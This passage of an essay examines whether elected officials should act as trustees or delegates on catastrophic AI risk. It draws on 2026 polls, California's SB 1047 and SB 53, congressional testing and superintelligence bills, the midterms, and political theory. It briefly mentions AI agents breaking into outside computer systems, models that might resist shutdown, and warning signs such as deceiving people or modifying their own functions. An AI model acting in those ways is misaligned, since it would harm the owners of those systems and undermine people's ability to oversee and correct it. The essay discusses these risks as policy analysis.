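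Jobs are a separate worry. In the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard young union members ask what AI would do to the careers they were just starting. He thought voters were angry less about any one thing than about a world slipping out of their control.

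These worries are hard to separate, even within one person. Theusch mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he went on to talk about *The Terminator*. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that wider anxiety about AI had affected how people saw data centres, but he warned against treating their practical objections as irrational.

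People fear different kinds of AI catastrophe. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Either could lead to the kind of disaster the testing bill is meant to prevent, but they would need different tests. Testers who checked whether a model will help a novice make a pathogen would learn little about whether it will resist being shut down.

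An official can therefore respond to public anger about AI without making a catastrophe any less likely. Blocking a data centre might please most of the district, but if the company builds it two counties away, the same models will come out at about the same time. Widespread restrictions could slow development and so affect safety. But a legislator who blocks the data centre and does nothing on the testing bill follows the preference voters are most likely to act on and ignores another that most of them also hold.

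### Impatience or distrust

Polls can't easily show whether people who reject a policy with late benefits are impatient or just doubt that the benefits will come. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews studied this question with a survey experiment on reform of Social Security, the American public pension system. They varied how long people would wait for the benefits.

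A longer wait puts off both impatient and distrustful people, so the effect of delay alone could not show which motive was responsible. Distrustful people mind the wait because, over twenty years, a pension reform has more time to go wrong and later politicians have more chances to spend the money on something else. If impatience were the cause, delay should put people off even when they expect the government to keep its promise, whereas if doubt were the cause, delay should matter mainly to those who don't expect that. Jacobs and Matthews concluded that uncertainty about the later benefits explained much of the discounting and that simple impatience explained it poorly. In a later article, *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), they found that people's willingness to accept costs now for benefits later depended on their confidence in the institutions that would have to deliver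 those benefits.

Pensions are an imperfect guide to AI. Pensioners can check whether their money has arrived, but people can't easily check whether a safety policy has prevented a catastrophe. Doubt that the promised benefit will arrive should therefore, if anything, be a bigger problem for AI safety. Impatience may be a smaller one, because many people think the danger is close.

With these invented figures, the effect of discounting depends heavily on the date of the danger. Counting a loss ten years away as a tenth of a loss today implies a very steep discount rate of about 26% a year. Even so, a loss three years away counts for half, so the bill's benefit is worth $25 billion a year, well above its $10 billion cost. Discounting alone brings the benefit below the cost only if the danger is more than about seven years away. Doubt about whether the government will run the tests properly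 can do so however near the danger is. If the voter puts the chance of proper testing below one in five, the $50 billion benefit falls below the cost even for a danger due next year. The two effects also multiply. With a danger three years away and a two-in-five chance of proper testing, the benefit is $10 billion, equal to the cost.

Most Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI properly, but they still want it to try. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to do so, a figure that had barely moved since 2023. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, 74% said no, up from 69% in April 2025. The 63% should not be read as a probability, since someone with little faith in regulators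 may still think them better than nothing.

Officials can respond to this kind of distrust. Nearly three-quarters of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a bill that let companies assess their own systems would presumably struggle to win public support. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that more than half of voters favoured leaving AI risk to international treaties, intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental organisations. Choosing credible testers could win over sceptics who would be unmoved by speeches about future generations. It would also improve the bill, which is a reason to take their doubts seriously rather than dismiss them as short-sighted.

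### When a delegate would also vote for the bill

A delegate who respects constituents' judgement would probably vote for the bill as described. Since 86% of adults favour independent standards and 9% oppose them, a district with a majority against would be unusual. An official who votes for such a bill need not claim to know better than the public, and the vote would not take much courage.

The trustee's dilemma could return if testing visibly raised prices or held back a product that people relied on. Support for the bill might then shrink quickly, since the cost of living was among the most important issues for 84% of adults in October. National polls are also a poor guide to opinion in the district with the large AI company, where constituents could lose their jobs because of a delay. In either case, a legislator who still thinks the bill is worthwhile may have to vote against what voters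 want, and would need a better justification than voters' impatience.

The bill must specify how dangerous a model has to be before the testers can stop its release, and none of the polls here asked about that threshold. A delegate therefore has no present preferences to follow, and must either consult constituents properly or use their own judgement, as a trustee would.

Voters can also be more cautious than officials. In 2026, President Trump opposed slowing AI development because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Most adults thought development was too fast, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. An official who sincerely shares the fear about China and votes against the testing bill is acting as a trustee. A delegate would follow the polls and vote for it.

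## What have elected officials done about catastrophic AI risk?

A vote on an AI bill rarely shows whether an official acted as a trustee or a delegate, because trustees and delegates can vote the same way. Officials' explanations are better evidence, though politicians choose them with an audience in mind. In California and Washington, most officials who explained a decision on catastrophic AI risk relied on their own judgment of the danger. This was true of both supporters and opponents of restrictions.

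### California's veto and the law a year later

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent harms such as mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

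Polls gave conflicting results on whether Californians supported SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found 70% in support and 13% opposed in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in support and 46% opposed after telling respondents that the bill could mean heavy fines for small startups and drive companies out of the state. Few voters can have known much about the bill beforehand, so both polls partly measured reactions to the pollsters' own descriptions of it. A delegate could fairly have concluded that voters wanted some kind of safety law, but would have struggled to show that they wanted SB 1047 in particular.

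Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill might hold back useful innovation and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. His objections are a trustee's reasons, because they rely on judgements about whether the bill would work rather than on polls. Burke thought a representative's judgement was most useful on this kind of question. Technology companies and several members of Congress had lobbied for the veto, but it is unclear whether they persuaded him.

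Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. Newsom said the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive.

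Newsom's delay resembles Burke's handling of the debtors' bill, except that Newsom's ended with a law. It is less clear whether his judgement as a trustee improved the result. SB 53 is easier to comply with and makes more of what companies do public, but a company can publish a poor plan and still release its model. Someone who valued SB 1047 mainly for its audits would say that Californians waited a year for less protection.

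### The testing bills in Congress

By September 2026, Congress had several AI safety bills to consider. That summer, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that they feared their companies' products threatened human existence. Most Americans wanted independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

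Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, had introduced the closest match to the testing bill a year earlier. Their bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate dangers including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally, and he wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

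In September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do to computer infrastructure. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they added. They based their case on what AI systems had done, as a trustee would, but a delegate following the polls would also have backed the bill, so neither senator had to choose between his own judgement and the public's.

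Other members had competing proposals.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
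| Mark Warner and Brian Schatz (Democrats) | Create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and access to new models at least 45 days before release |
| Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules |

Warner tried to pass his bill on 29 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, blocked it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives both sides' reasons. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing. Schatz asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market flotations in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Cruz replied that he shared the worries about safety,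 but that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", a federal answer to the patchwork of state laws, and a bill that Congress had not written "hastily or in a closed manner".

Cruz's objection is reasonable for a trustee to make, since a senator can know more than most voters about how to design a regulator. But it also shows how a delay can continue after the reasons for it are gone. Cruz said he was working on his own catastrophic risk bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. That same day Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators would even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. State law was one obstacle to agreement. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington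 block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would have given the federal government that power and also overridden state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed replacing state laws with a federal standard that was too weak.

Someone who wanted AI regulated could therefore vote against any of these bills in good conscience. An official who opposes the Obernolte and Trahan bill may think it does too much, or that it isn't worth losing laws like SB 53 for three years. A delegate can't learn from polls about "safety standards" how to weigh these objections.

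### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Sanders, a senator from Vermont, and Casar, a congressman from Texas, wanted to go much further. Their bill would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Developers would have to submit plans to a new department before building an advanced model and get its approval before releasing one.

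Sanders presented this as his own judgement, saying that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, "it is irresponsible in my view" to let them build more advanced products. He compared the possible disaster to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar argued that no other industry sets its own limits on the risks it imposes on the public. He added that the bill would leave many AI systems alone and he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

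Polls on a pause conflict, so it is unclear whether the two sponsors went further than the public wanted, but they did go further than some campaigners wanted. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The details of the ban also require judgement that polls could hardly replace. Existing models can deceive people to some degree, so a regulator who applied the list of warning signs strictly might ban much ordinary AI, while one who applied it loosely might ban nothing. Voters can say they want superintelligence banned without having a view on how strictly to apply the list.

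Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, spoke more like a delegate that week. He said the American people were "deeply concerned" about AI's risks, and called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. He and Sanders both wanted President Trump to raise AI safety with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington. Khanna argued from public concern and Sanders from the companies' admissions, but either argument could support an agreement with China.

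Sanders's tone grew more urgent after the November election. He declared a national emergency over AI and, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue "all over the country". He said that people in the Senate were "beginning to wake up", and asked whether they would do so fast enough. He was now arguing both that the danger is real and that voters have noticed it.

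### The Speaker's decision to wait

The House of Representatives was due to leave Washington in mid-September and return after the election. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep members there until they passed AI safeguards. The group conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but they thought the need to act was beyond reasonable disagreement (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

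Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, refused to legislate before the election because he thought warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and believed the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". He said they could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, and he ruled out a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China". Two weeks later, after lunch at the White House with Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" and further deliberation, but did not promise a bill.

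By then most voters wanted development to slow down, so Johnson was not acting as their delegate. His stated reasons fit the trustee model, because each is a judgement about what would be good for the country, but they are not equally strong. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival, so its failure to slow down doesn't show that it thinks moving fast is safe. The point about China is a better argument against a moratorium than against testing, and neither the Hawley and Blumenthal bill nor Warner's proposed to stop AI development.

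At the end of that day, Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed some steps that the signatories acknowledged might eventually make sense as law. When a reporter asked Trump why he trusted technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people."

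Johnson represents one district in Louisiana, but as Speaker he largely controls which bills reach the House floor. His decision to wait, unlike an ordinary member's vote, therefore substituted his judgement for everyone else's. The other members never had to vote, so voters went into the election without a record of who would have supported testing. They could not distinguish a trustee who would have defied the district for the sake of safety from any other member.

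Congress came closer to acting on consumers' electricity costs than on catastrophic AI risk. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on those costs as the only AI legislation with a plausible chance of passing before the election. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, sponsored one such bill to stop grid upgrades for data centres from raising household electricity bills, but it also failed.

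### A trustee's argument for speed

In 2026 the most powerful trustee in the country argued against caution on AI, though people who worry about catastrophic AI risk often assume that trustees will be more cautious than delegates.

On 14 September Trump posted on Truth Social that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and compared it to the investigations and impeachments of his first term. He wrote that AI and data centres would drive more economic growth than oil or the internet, and that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". At the United Nations the following week he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that America was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead.

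Trump made two claims that need different answers. The first is that the danger is not real. He and worried voters disagree here about the evidence, and if he is right, any money or effort spent on preventing the danger is wasted. The second is that the country that leads in AI will gain an enormous and lasting advantage. Someone could believe this and still take the danger seriously.

Like the case for caution, the claim about a race gives the public a reason to accept something unwelcome now, such as rapid change or a data centre next door, for a later national benefit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that losing the lead to China would cost the United States $10 trillion, and that delays from the testing bill raise the chance of losing it by one in 200 each year. The expected loss is then $50 billion a year, which equals the official's estimate of the bill's benefit. The tests cost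 another $10 billion, so the official votes no, while still believing in the danger and caring just as much about the future. If the delays raise the chance by only one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion, the total cost is $20 billion, and the official votes yes.

The dispute therefore depends largely on how much of its lead the United States would lose by spending a few months on testing. If that lead is large, as Trump said, the country could presumably stay ahead despite some delay, which weakens the argument for speed. Being first to build a superintelligent system would also bring little advantage if the country that built it couldn't control it, so the argument for speed is much stronger for someone who has already dismissed that risk. But a president who thinks a rival government will build the same system with less care has a serious reason to want to build it first. An agreement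 with inspections, as Khanna proposed, would reduce the conflict between testing and staying ahead, though Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Trump had made an even plainer trustee's argument about data centres. In August he wrote that the only reason communities should not want them was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor", as Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports. Most Americans opposed having one nearby, so he was putting his own judgement above public opinion, as Burke had told the voters of Bristol a representative should.

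He was not following his own party's voters either, since over half of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. He might instead call himself a promissory representative. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and to support AI development. Trump did both, repealing the order on his first day back in office. But few voters can have been thinking about hacking by swarms of AI agents in 2024, so the promise is a weak guide to what they would have authorised two years later.

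A trustee can reach either conclusion but owes voters reasons. Opponents can examine and answer an argument about a "race with China." A claim that the warning is a "hoax" is much harder to discuss, because it implies that the people giving the warning are dishonest. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina who was about to retire and had no more elections to fear, rejected the word. He still thought regulation should begin with the industry, perhaps with some of its rules written into law later. His view fell between the president's and the Democrats'.

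### Britain's decision not to rush

An official can also accept the danger and still decline to regulate. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, spoke at the Royal Society in October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. But he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

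Instead of legislating, Sunak set up a government institute to test advanced models, arguing that companies should not be "marking their own homework". In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published that June, about six in ten people in Britain had said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Sunak overrode that preference for the time being and gave his reasons, which makes him a fairly clear trustee. He argued for learning before legislating, and that argument would have become weaker as the institute learned more.

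The Labour Party then won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. This was a simple case of promissory representation, but the government had not introduced the bill by the end of 2025. The delay suggests that governments can easily postpone a promise about catastrophic risk when voters are not watching for it.

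### What the midterms can tell us

In November 2026, American voters had their first chance to judge a Congress that had debated AI catastrophe and done nothing about it. Democrats took both chambers from the Republicans who had led them, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

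Several election results look like voters' judgments on AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who had called for a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, won his Senate race in Michigan. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster. When it published, 15 House Republicans had lost, and 13 of them were boosters, as were two of the five defeated Republican senators.

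Those scores are hard to interpret without the scores of the Republicans who kept their seats. If most of them were boosters too, heavy Republican losses would include many boosters even if nobody had voted on the basis of AI. Newsweek's averages suggest that safety had little to do with the losses. Members of the two parties scored similarly on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and party predicted a member's position only on data centres. By this measure, a voter who switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of AI was mostly choosing a different position on data centres.

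The results of AI campaign spending also suggest that voters were not rewarding safety. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light regulation and a national rulebook to replace state laws. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either group supported lost. If voters had been rewarding safety, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's, so it is more likely that these candidates lost because they were Republicans.

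Leading the Future's largest loss in a competitive race was the $4.8 million it spent on Graham. It put most of its general election money into safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. White (2026) describes the same habit among cryptocurrency super PACs in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The main crypto group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate of about 92% is weak evidence of influence because most of its candidates were already favoured to win.

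The two AI networks opposed each other in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about the issue had two candidates to choose from. The result is better evidence of the limits of money than of public support for regulation.

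Many voters never heard the argument about AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that the advertisements from the two networks' super PACs largely avoided mentioning AI. Someone who voted against a candidate after watching an advertisement about crime or taxes was not giving an opinion on loss of control, whoever paid for the advertisement. Groups on the Democratic side spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, mostly alongside attacks over corruption and the cost of living. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, which is strong evidence of their views on data centres but little evidence of whether they would accept paying more for AI, or getting it later, in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe.

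Even El-Sayed's victory is hard to interpret. He called AI the most important issue of the election, but he tied it to jobs and affordability, and he was a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats. Isolating the effect of catastrophic risk would require a race between two similar candidates who differed only on a bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's, and voters who knew about the difference. Neither chamber had held a vote that could have led to such a race.

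### How the winners explained their plans

On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to become majority leader. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he asked for a plan to regulate AI from the first day, with independent evaluation of models and protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control.

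Hickenlooper wrote in a letter that Americans were "desperately looking to Washington for leadership". He said they worried about young people's careers, families' energy bills and farmers' water, but he cited AI experts for the growing risk of a catastrophic incident. So he used a delegate's argument for acting on AI in general and a trustee's argument for acting on catastrophe. He seems to have judged the public's fears quite accurately. He warned of "profound and irreversible" consequences and was also open about an electoral motive, calling the next two years an "audition" and hoping that voters would see Democrats as the party they could trust "to act in their best interests".

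Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation and legal liability for developers. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that he wanted the American people, rather than a few technology executives, to decide how AI develops. Schumer said soon after the election that protecting consumers from data centres' energy costs would be among his priorities. Both could claim support from voters, but only Van Hollen's plan would do much about a dangerous model.

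Schumer led the Senate's work on AI in 2023, much of it behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the closed meetings a consequential mistake and want the next leader to work in public. Public hearings are one of the few ways for voters to see a trustee's reasons, though private meetings may help senators learn and some test results have to stay confidential.

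Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that the Democrats' plans faced steep odds of becoming law while Trump remained president. Three days after the election, he promised to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. On 4 December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) described Democrats as still preparing to act when they took control in January. Any 2026 bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

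Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a testing bill would need at least four Republicans, one of whom could be Hawley, who is already in favour. Overriding a veto would take at least eleven Republicans, along with two-thirds of the House. Democrats could also attach AI rules to one of the spending or defence bills that Congress has to pass every year. That would make the rules harder for Trump to veto, but voters would be less able to tell which members supported them and which only wanted the rest of the bill to pass.

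## When may an official override voters for the sake of future safety?

Newsom, Johnson and Trump each gave reasons for putting their own judgement about AI above what many voters seemed to want. Giving reasons can't be enough to justify overriding voters, since almost any politician can do it. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) sets a stricter standard. A representative may depart from constituents' wishes, but must not be persistently at odds with them, and must explain any disagreement in terms of the constituents' own interests.

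The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Pitkin's view that a representative must act independently while the people somehow act through the representative, so there must be "no serious persistent conflict between them". In her view, the representative need not always do what people wish, but must treat them as "capable of action and judgment", and their wishes must still be able to make a difference.

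By this standard, "the party needed my vote" is not an adequate explanation, because it concerns the party's interests. Neither is "you wouldn't understand", because it implies that voters are incapable of judgement. An official who tells doubtful voters which dangerous models the tests identified last year has at least offered the right kind of explanation.

Faulting officials only for "persistent" departures from voters' wishes suits ordinary politics, where a member casts hundreds of votes and constituents can notice a pattern. It is a problem for AI, because an official who agreed with voters 200 times and then defied them once, on an irreversible decision, would pass the test. For catastrophic risk, the test has to consider the size of a departure as well as how often departures happen.

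Andeweg and Thomassen (2005), in *Modes of Political Representation*, concluded from Pitkin's work that the choice between trustee and delegate has no general answer. Many Dutch members of parliament seem to agree. The share who thought members should follow their own judgement instead of their party's voters fell from 71% in 1972 to 40% in 2001, when another 40% said it depended. An official who takes this last view needs to know which circumstances justify overriding voters.

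### The argument for overriding voters

Suppose most voters in a district oppose the testing bill and their representative wants to vote for it anyway. The representative could argue as follows.

1. Voters and the representative share an aim, avoiding an AI catastrophe at a reasonable price, and disagree only about whether the bill is a good means to it.
2. The representative knows more than voters do about whether the bill would work.
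3. Nobody could undo the catastrophe.
4. If the representative waits for voters to agree, the catastrophe may come first, and then it will be too late to correct the mistake.
5. If the bill is a mistake, a later majority can repeal it and the country will recover most of what it lost.

Therefore the representative may vote for the bill against voters' present preferences.

The argument fails without the fifth premise, which is easy to leave out. If the bill could also do permanent damage, the third and fourth premises would count against passing it as well as against waiting.

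**Shared aims.** One way to tell a dispute about means from one about aims is to ask whether voters would want the bill if they believed the representative's estimate of the danger. Of the voters described earlier, the disbeliever would, but the impatient one might not, and then the representative's expertise is irrelevant. The one who doubts the government disagrees about means, but may know as much about its incompetence as the representative does. Voters may also want a say for its own sake, so someone can share the aim of safety and still object to having no part in the decision.

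*Administration as Democratic Trustee Representation* (Jackson, 2024) defends trustees partly because they know more than citizens. Jackson argues that when a matter is too complex for ordinary citizens to form a view, only a trustee can act on their behalf. A trustee's duty to serve people's best interests must also include providing some security. Citizens may not know which measures would stop a deadly virus, and a trustee need not apologise for "following the science".

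Jackson writes about government agencies, which employ specialists, but most legislators are not specialists in any field related to AI. A bigger difficulty is that experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how soon it might come, so a representative who wants to follow the experts must first decide which ones to follow.

But disagreement among experts doesn't automatically favour doing nothing. With the invented figures used earlier, the bill breaks even if testing lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. Suppose one group of experts estimates the reduction at 1 in 200 and another at 1 in 10,000. A representative who weights the two groups equally gets an average of about 1 in 390, which makes the bill worth more than twice its cost. The bill would roughly break even if the representative gave the first group only 18% of the weight.

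But voters can do this sum without special knowledge. It also gives a lot of power to whoever offers the most alarming number, so the representative has to ask how each group reached its estimate. Officials are more likely to have an advantage on narrower questions, such as whether testers found the dangerous abilities deliberately planted in a model, or whether a company ignored a bad result. The second premise is therefore much stronger when applied to the quality of the tests than to the chance of catastrophe.

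**Irreversible harm.** Human extinction would be completely irreversible, because nobody would remain to learn from it. Many other catastrophes people fear from AI would be terrible but not final. After a pandemic that killed ten million people, voters could still change policy, though that would not bring anyone back. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since some patients will die if testing holds up a useful drug by six months. Trump's argument about the race with China also concerns a loss that might be permanent. The third premise therefore supports caution only if the irreversible losses from going ahead are larger or more likely than those from holding back.

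**No time to wait.** The case for acting now depends heavily on when the danger will begin and how long testers need to prepare. The official estimates that each year of testing brings $50 billion in expected benefits and costs $10 billion. Spending two years persuading voters first would give up $100 billion in expected benefits to save $20 billion. But if the danger won't begin for five years and testers need three years to prepare, the official can spend two years persuading voters without losing any of those benefits, and still save the $20 billion.

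An official who expects the danger soon has the best excuse for not consulting anyone, so the forecast deserves close scrutiny. Some safety measures do have a known deadline. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and no later law can recover every copy. An official who wants the model tested before publication therefore can't wait to see whether its release causes harm.

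**A recoverable mistake.** If the testing bill turns out to be a mistake, it can mostly be undone. A later legislature can repeal it, and companies can release the models they held back. Some harm will remain, including any lead lost to a rival country. A policy that drove most AI developers abroad would be much harder to undo, because repealing it might not bring them back.

The argument for overriding voters can succeed, but in fewer cases than its supporters might like. It is strongest when the dispute is about how well a safety measure works, the deadline is near, and the measure is easy to withdraw.

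### Political equality

A member of the US House of Representatives acts for roughly 760,000 people. When the member overrides most of them, one person's opinion settles the matter. One can object to this even if the member is right. Powell (2004) writes in *Political Representation in Comparative Politics*, "A benevolent dictatorship is not a representative democracy". For Powell, democracy requires not only policies that match what citizens want but also institutions that reliably connect policy to citizens' wishes, above all free and competitive elections in which everyone can take part equally.

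The member can reply that everyone had an equal vote in deciding who would decide. This answers the charge of dictatorship well, but it assumes that voters meant to hand over their judgement. Andeweg and Thomassen asked Dutch politicians and voters whether it mattered more to turn citizens' views into policy or to win citizens' support for the party's own views. Two-thirds of the members of parliament chose winning support, while between 76% and 85% of voters in three surveys chose turning citizens' views into policy. The surveys are more than twenty years old and cover one country, but they show how easily an official can claim an authority that voters don't think they gave. A candidate who openly asked for that authority, like the instructed trustee described earlier, has a much stronger claim to it.

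Jackson replies instead that a country of hundreds of millions has no single will for an official to defy. Most citizens have no settled view on most policies, and survey answers change when pollsters reword the question. This is convincing about details such as the testing bill's danger threshold, where the public has no opinion to override. But the reply fails where a large majority holds a stable view after hearing both sides. An official can't consistently cite polls that favour a safety law and deny that public opinion exists when most respondents oppose it.

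The objection is also weaker against some officials than others. A law needs the agreement of many legislators, each answerable to different voters, and in the United States it usually needs the president's as well. Jackson thinks each additional representative body can add to a decision's legitimacy. An executive order needs only one person's agreement, so a president who overrides the public has more to justify than a rank-and-file House member who casts one of 435 votes.

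### Error and capture

Under some conditions, a majority is less likely to be wrong than one person. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a version of this in 1785. Suppose that each of 10,001 voters has a 51% chance of being right about whether the testing bill would do more good than harm, and that their errors are independent. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time, more often than an expert who is right 90% of the time.

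By the same calculation, if each voter has a 49% chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Voters' errors also aren't independent, because voters watch the same advertisements and read the same news. Condorcet's theorem therefore doesn't show that voters will judge AI better than a trustee would. But because it shows that a majority can be much wiser than its average member, an official can't justify overriding voters merely by knowing more than the average voter. The official has to explain why so many people are making the same mistake.

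Capture is a worse problem than honest error because it can bias the official's decisions in the same direction every time. In *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, Przeworski, Stokes and Manin ask why rulers who can enforce rules against people's wishes would act in those people's best interests. An official who learns about AI mainly from the companies that build it may come to share their view that testing is premature, even if no one offers a bribe.

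A safety movement can capture an official too. The same small group might supply the official's risk estimates, policy staff and campaign money, and an official surrounded by people who expect a catastrophe may stop noticing evidence against it. Good intentions don't prevent this and may make it worse, since officials who believe they are saving the world may be less inclined to doubt their advisers.

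Ignoring opinion polls frees an official from pressure by voters but not from the influence of donors or advisers, so trustees who call themselves independent on that basis are wrong. It may even make the official more dependent on donors and advisers, because voters are one of the few sources of pressure that companies and campaigners don't control.

A better reply is that voters can be captured as well. Jackson points out that what looks like the popular will may be the work of elites and manipulators, and both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on advertising in 2026. But persuading a whole electorate is expensive and visible, while persuading one committee chair may take little money and go unnoticed. The sensible response is to make an override harder to buy by taking evidence from opponents in public, disclosing meetings and donations, and using testers who depend on neither the companies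 nor the campaigners for money.

### Paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in an influential account that *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) summarises, defines paternalism as interfering with someone's autonomy without their consent, in the belief that it will benefit them. Overriding voters for their own safety fits this definition rather well.

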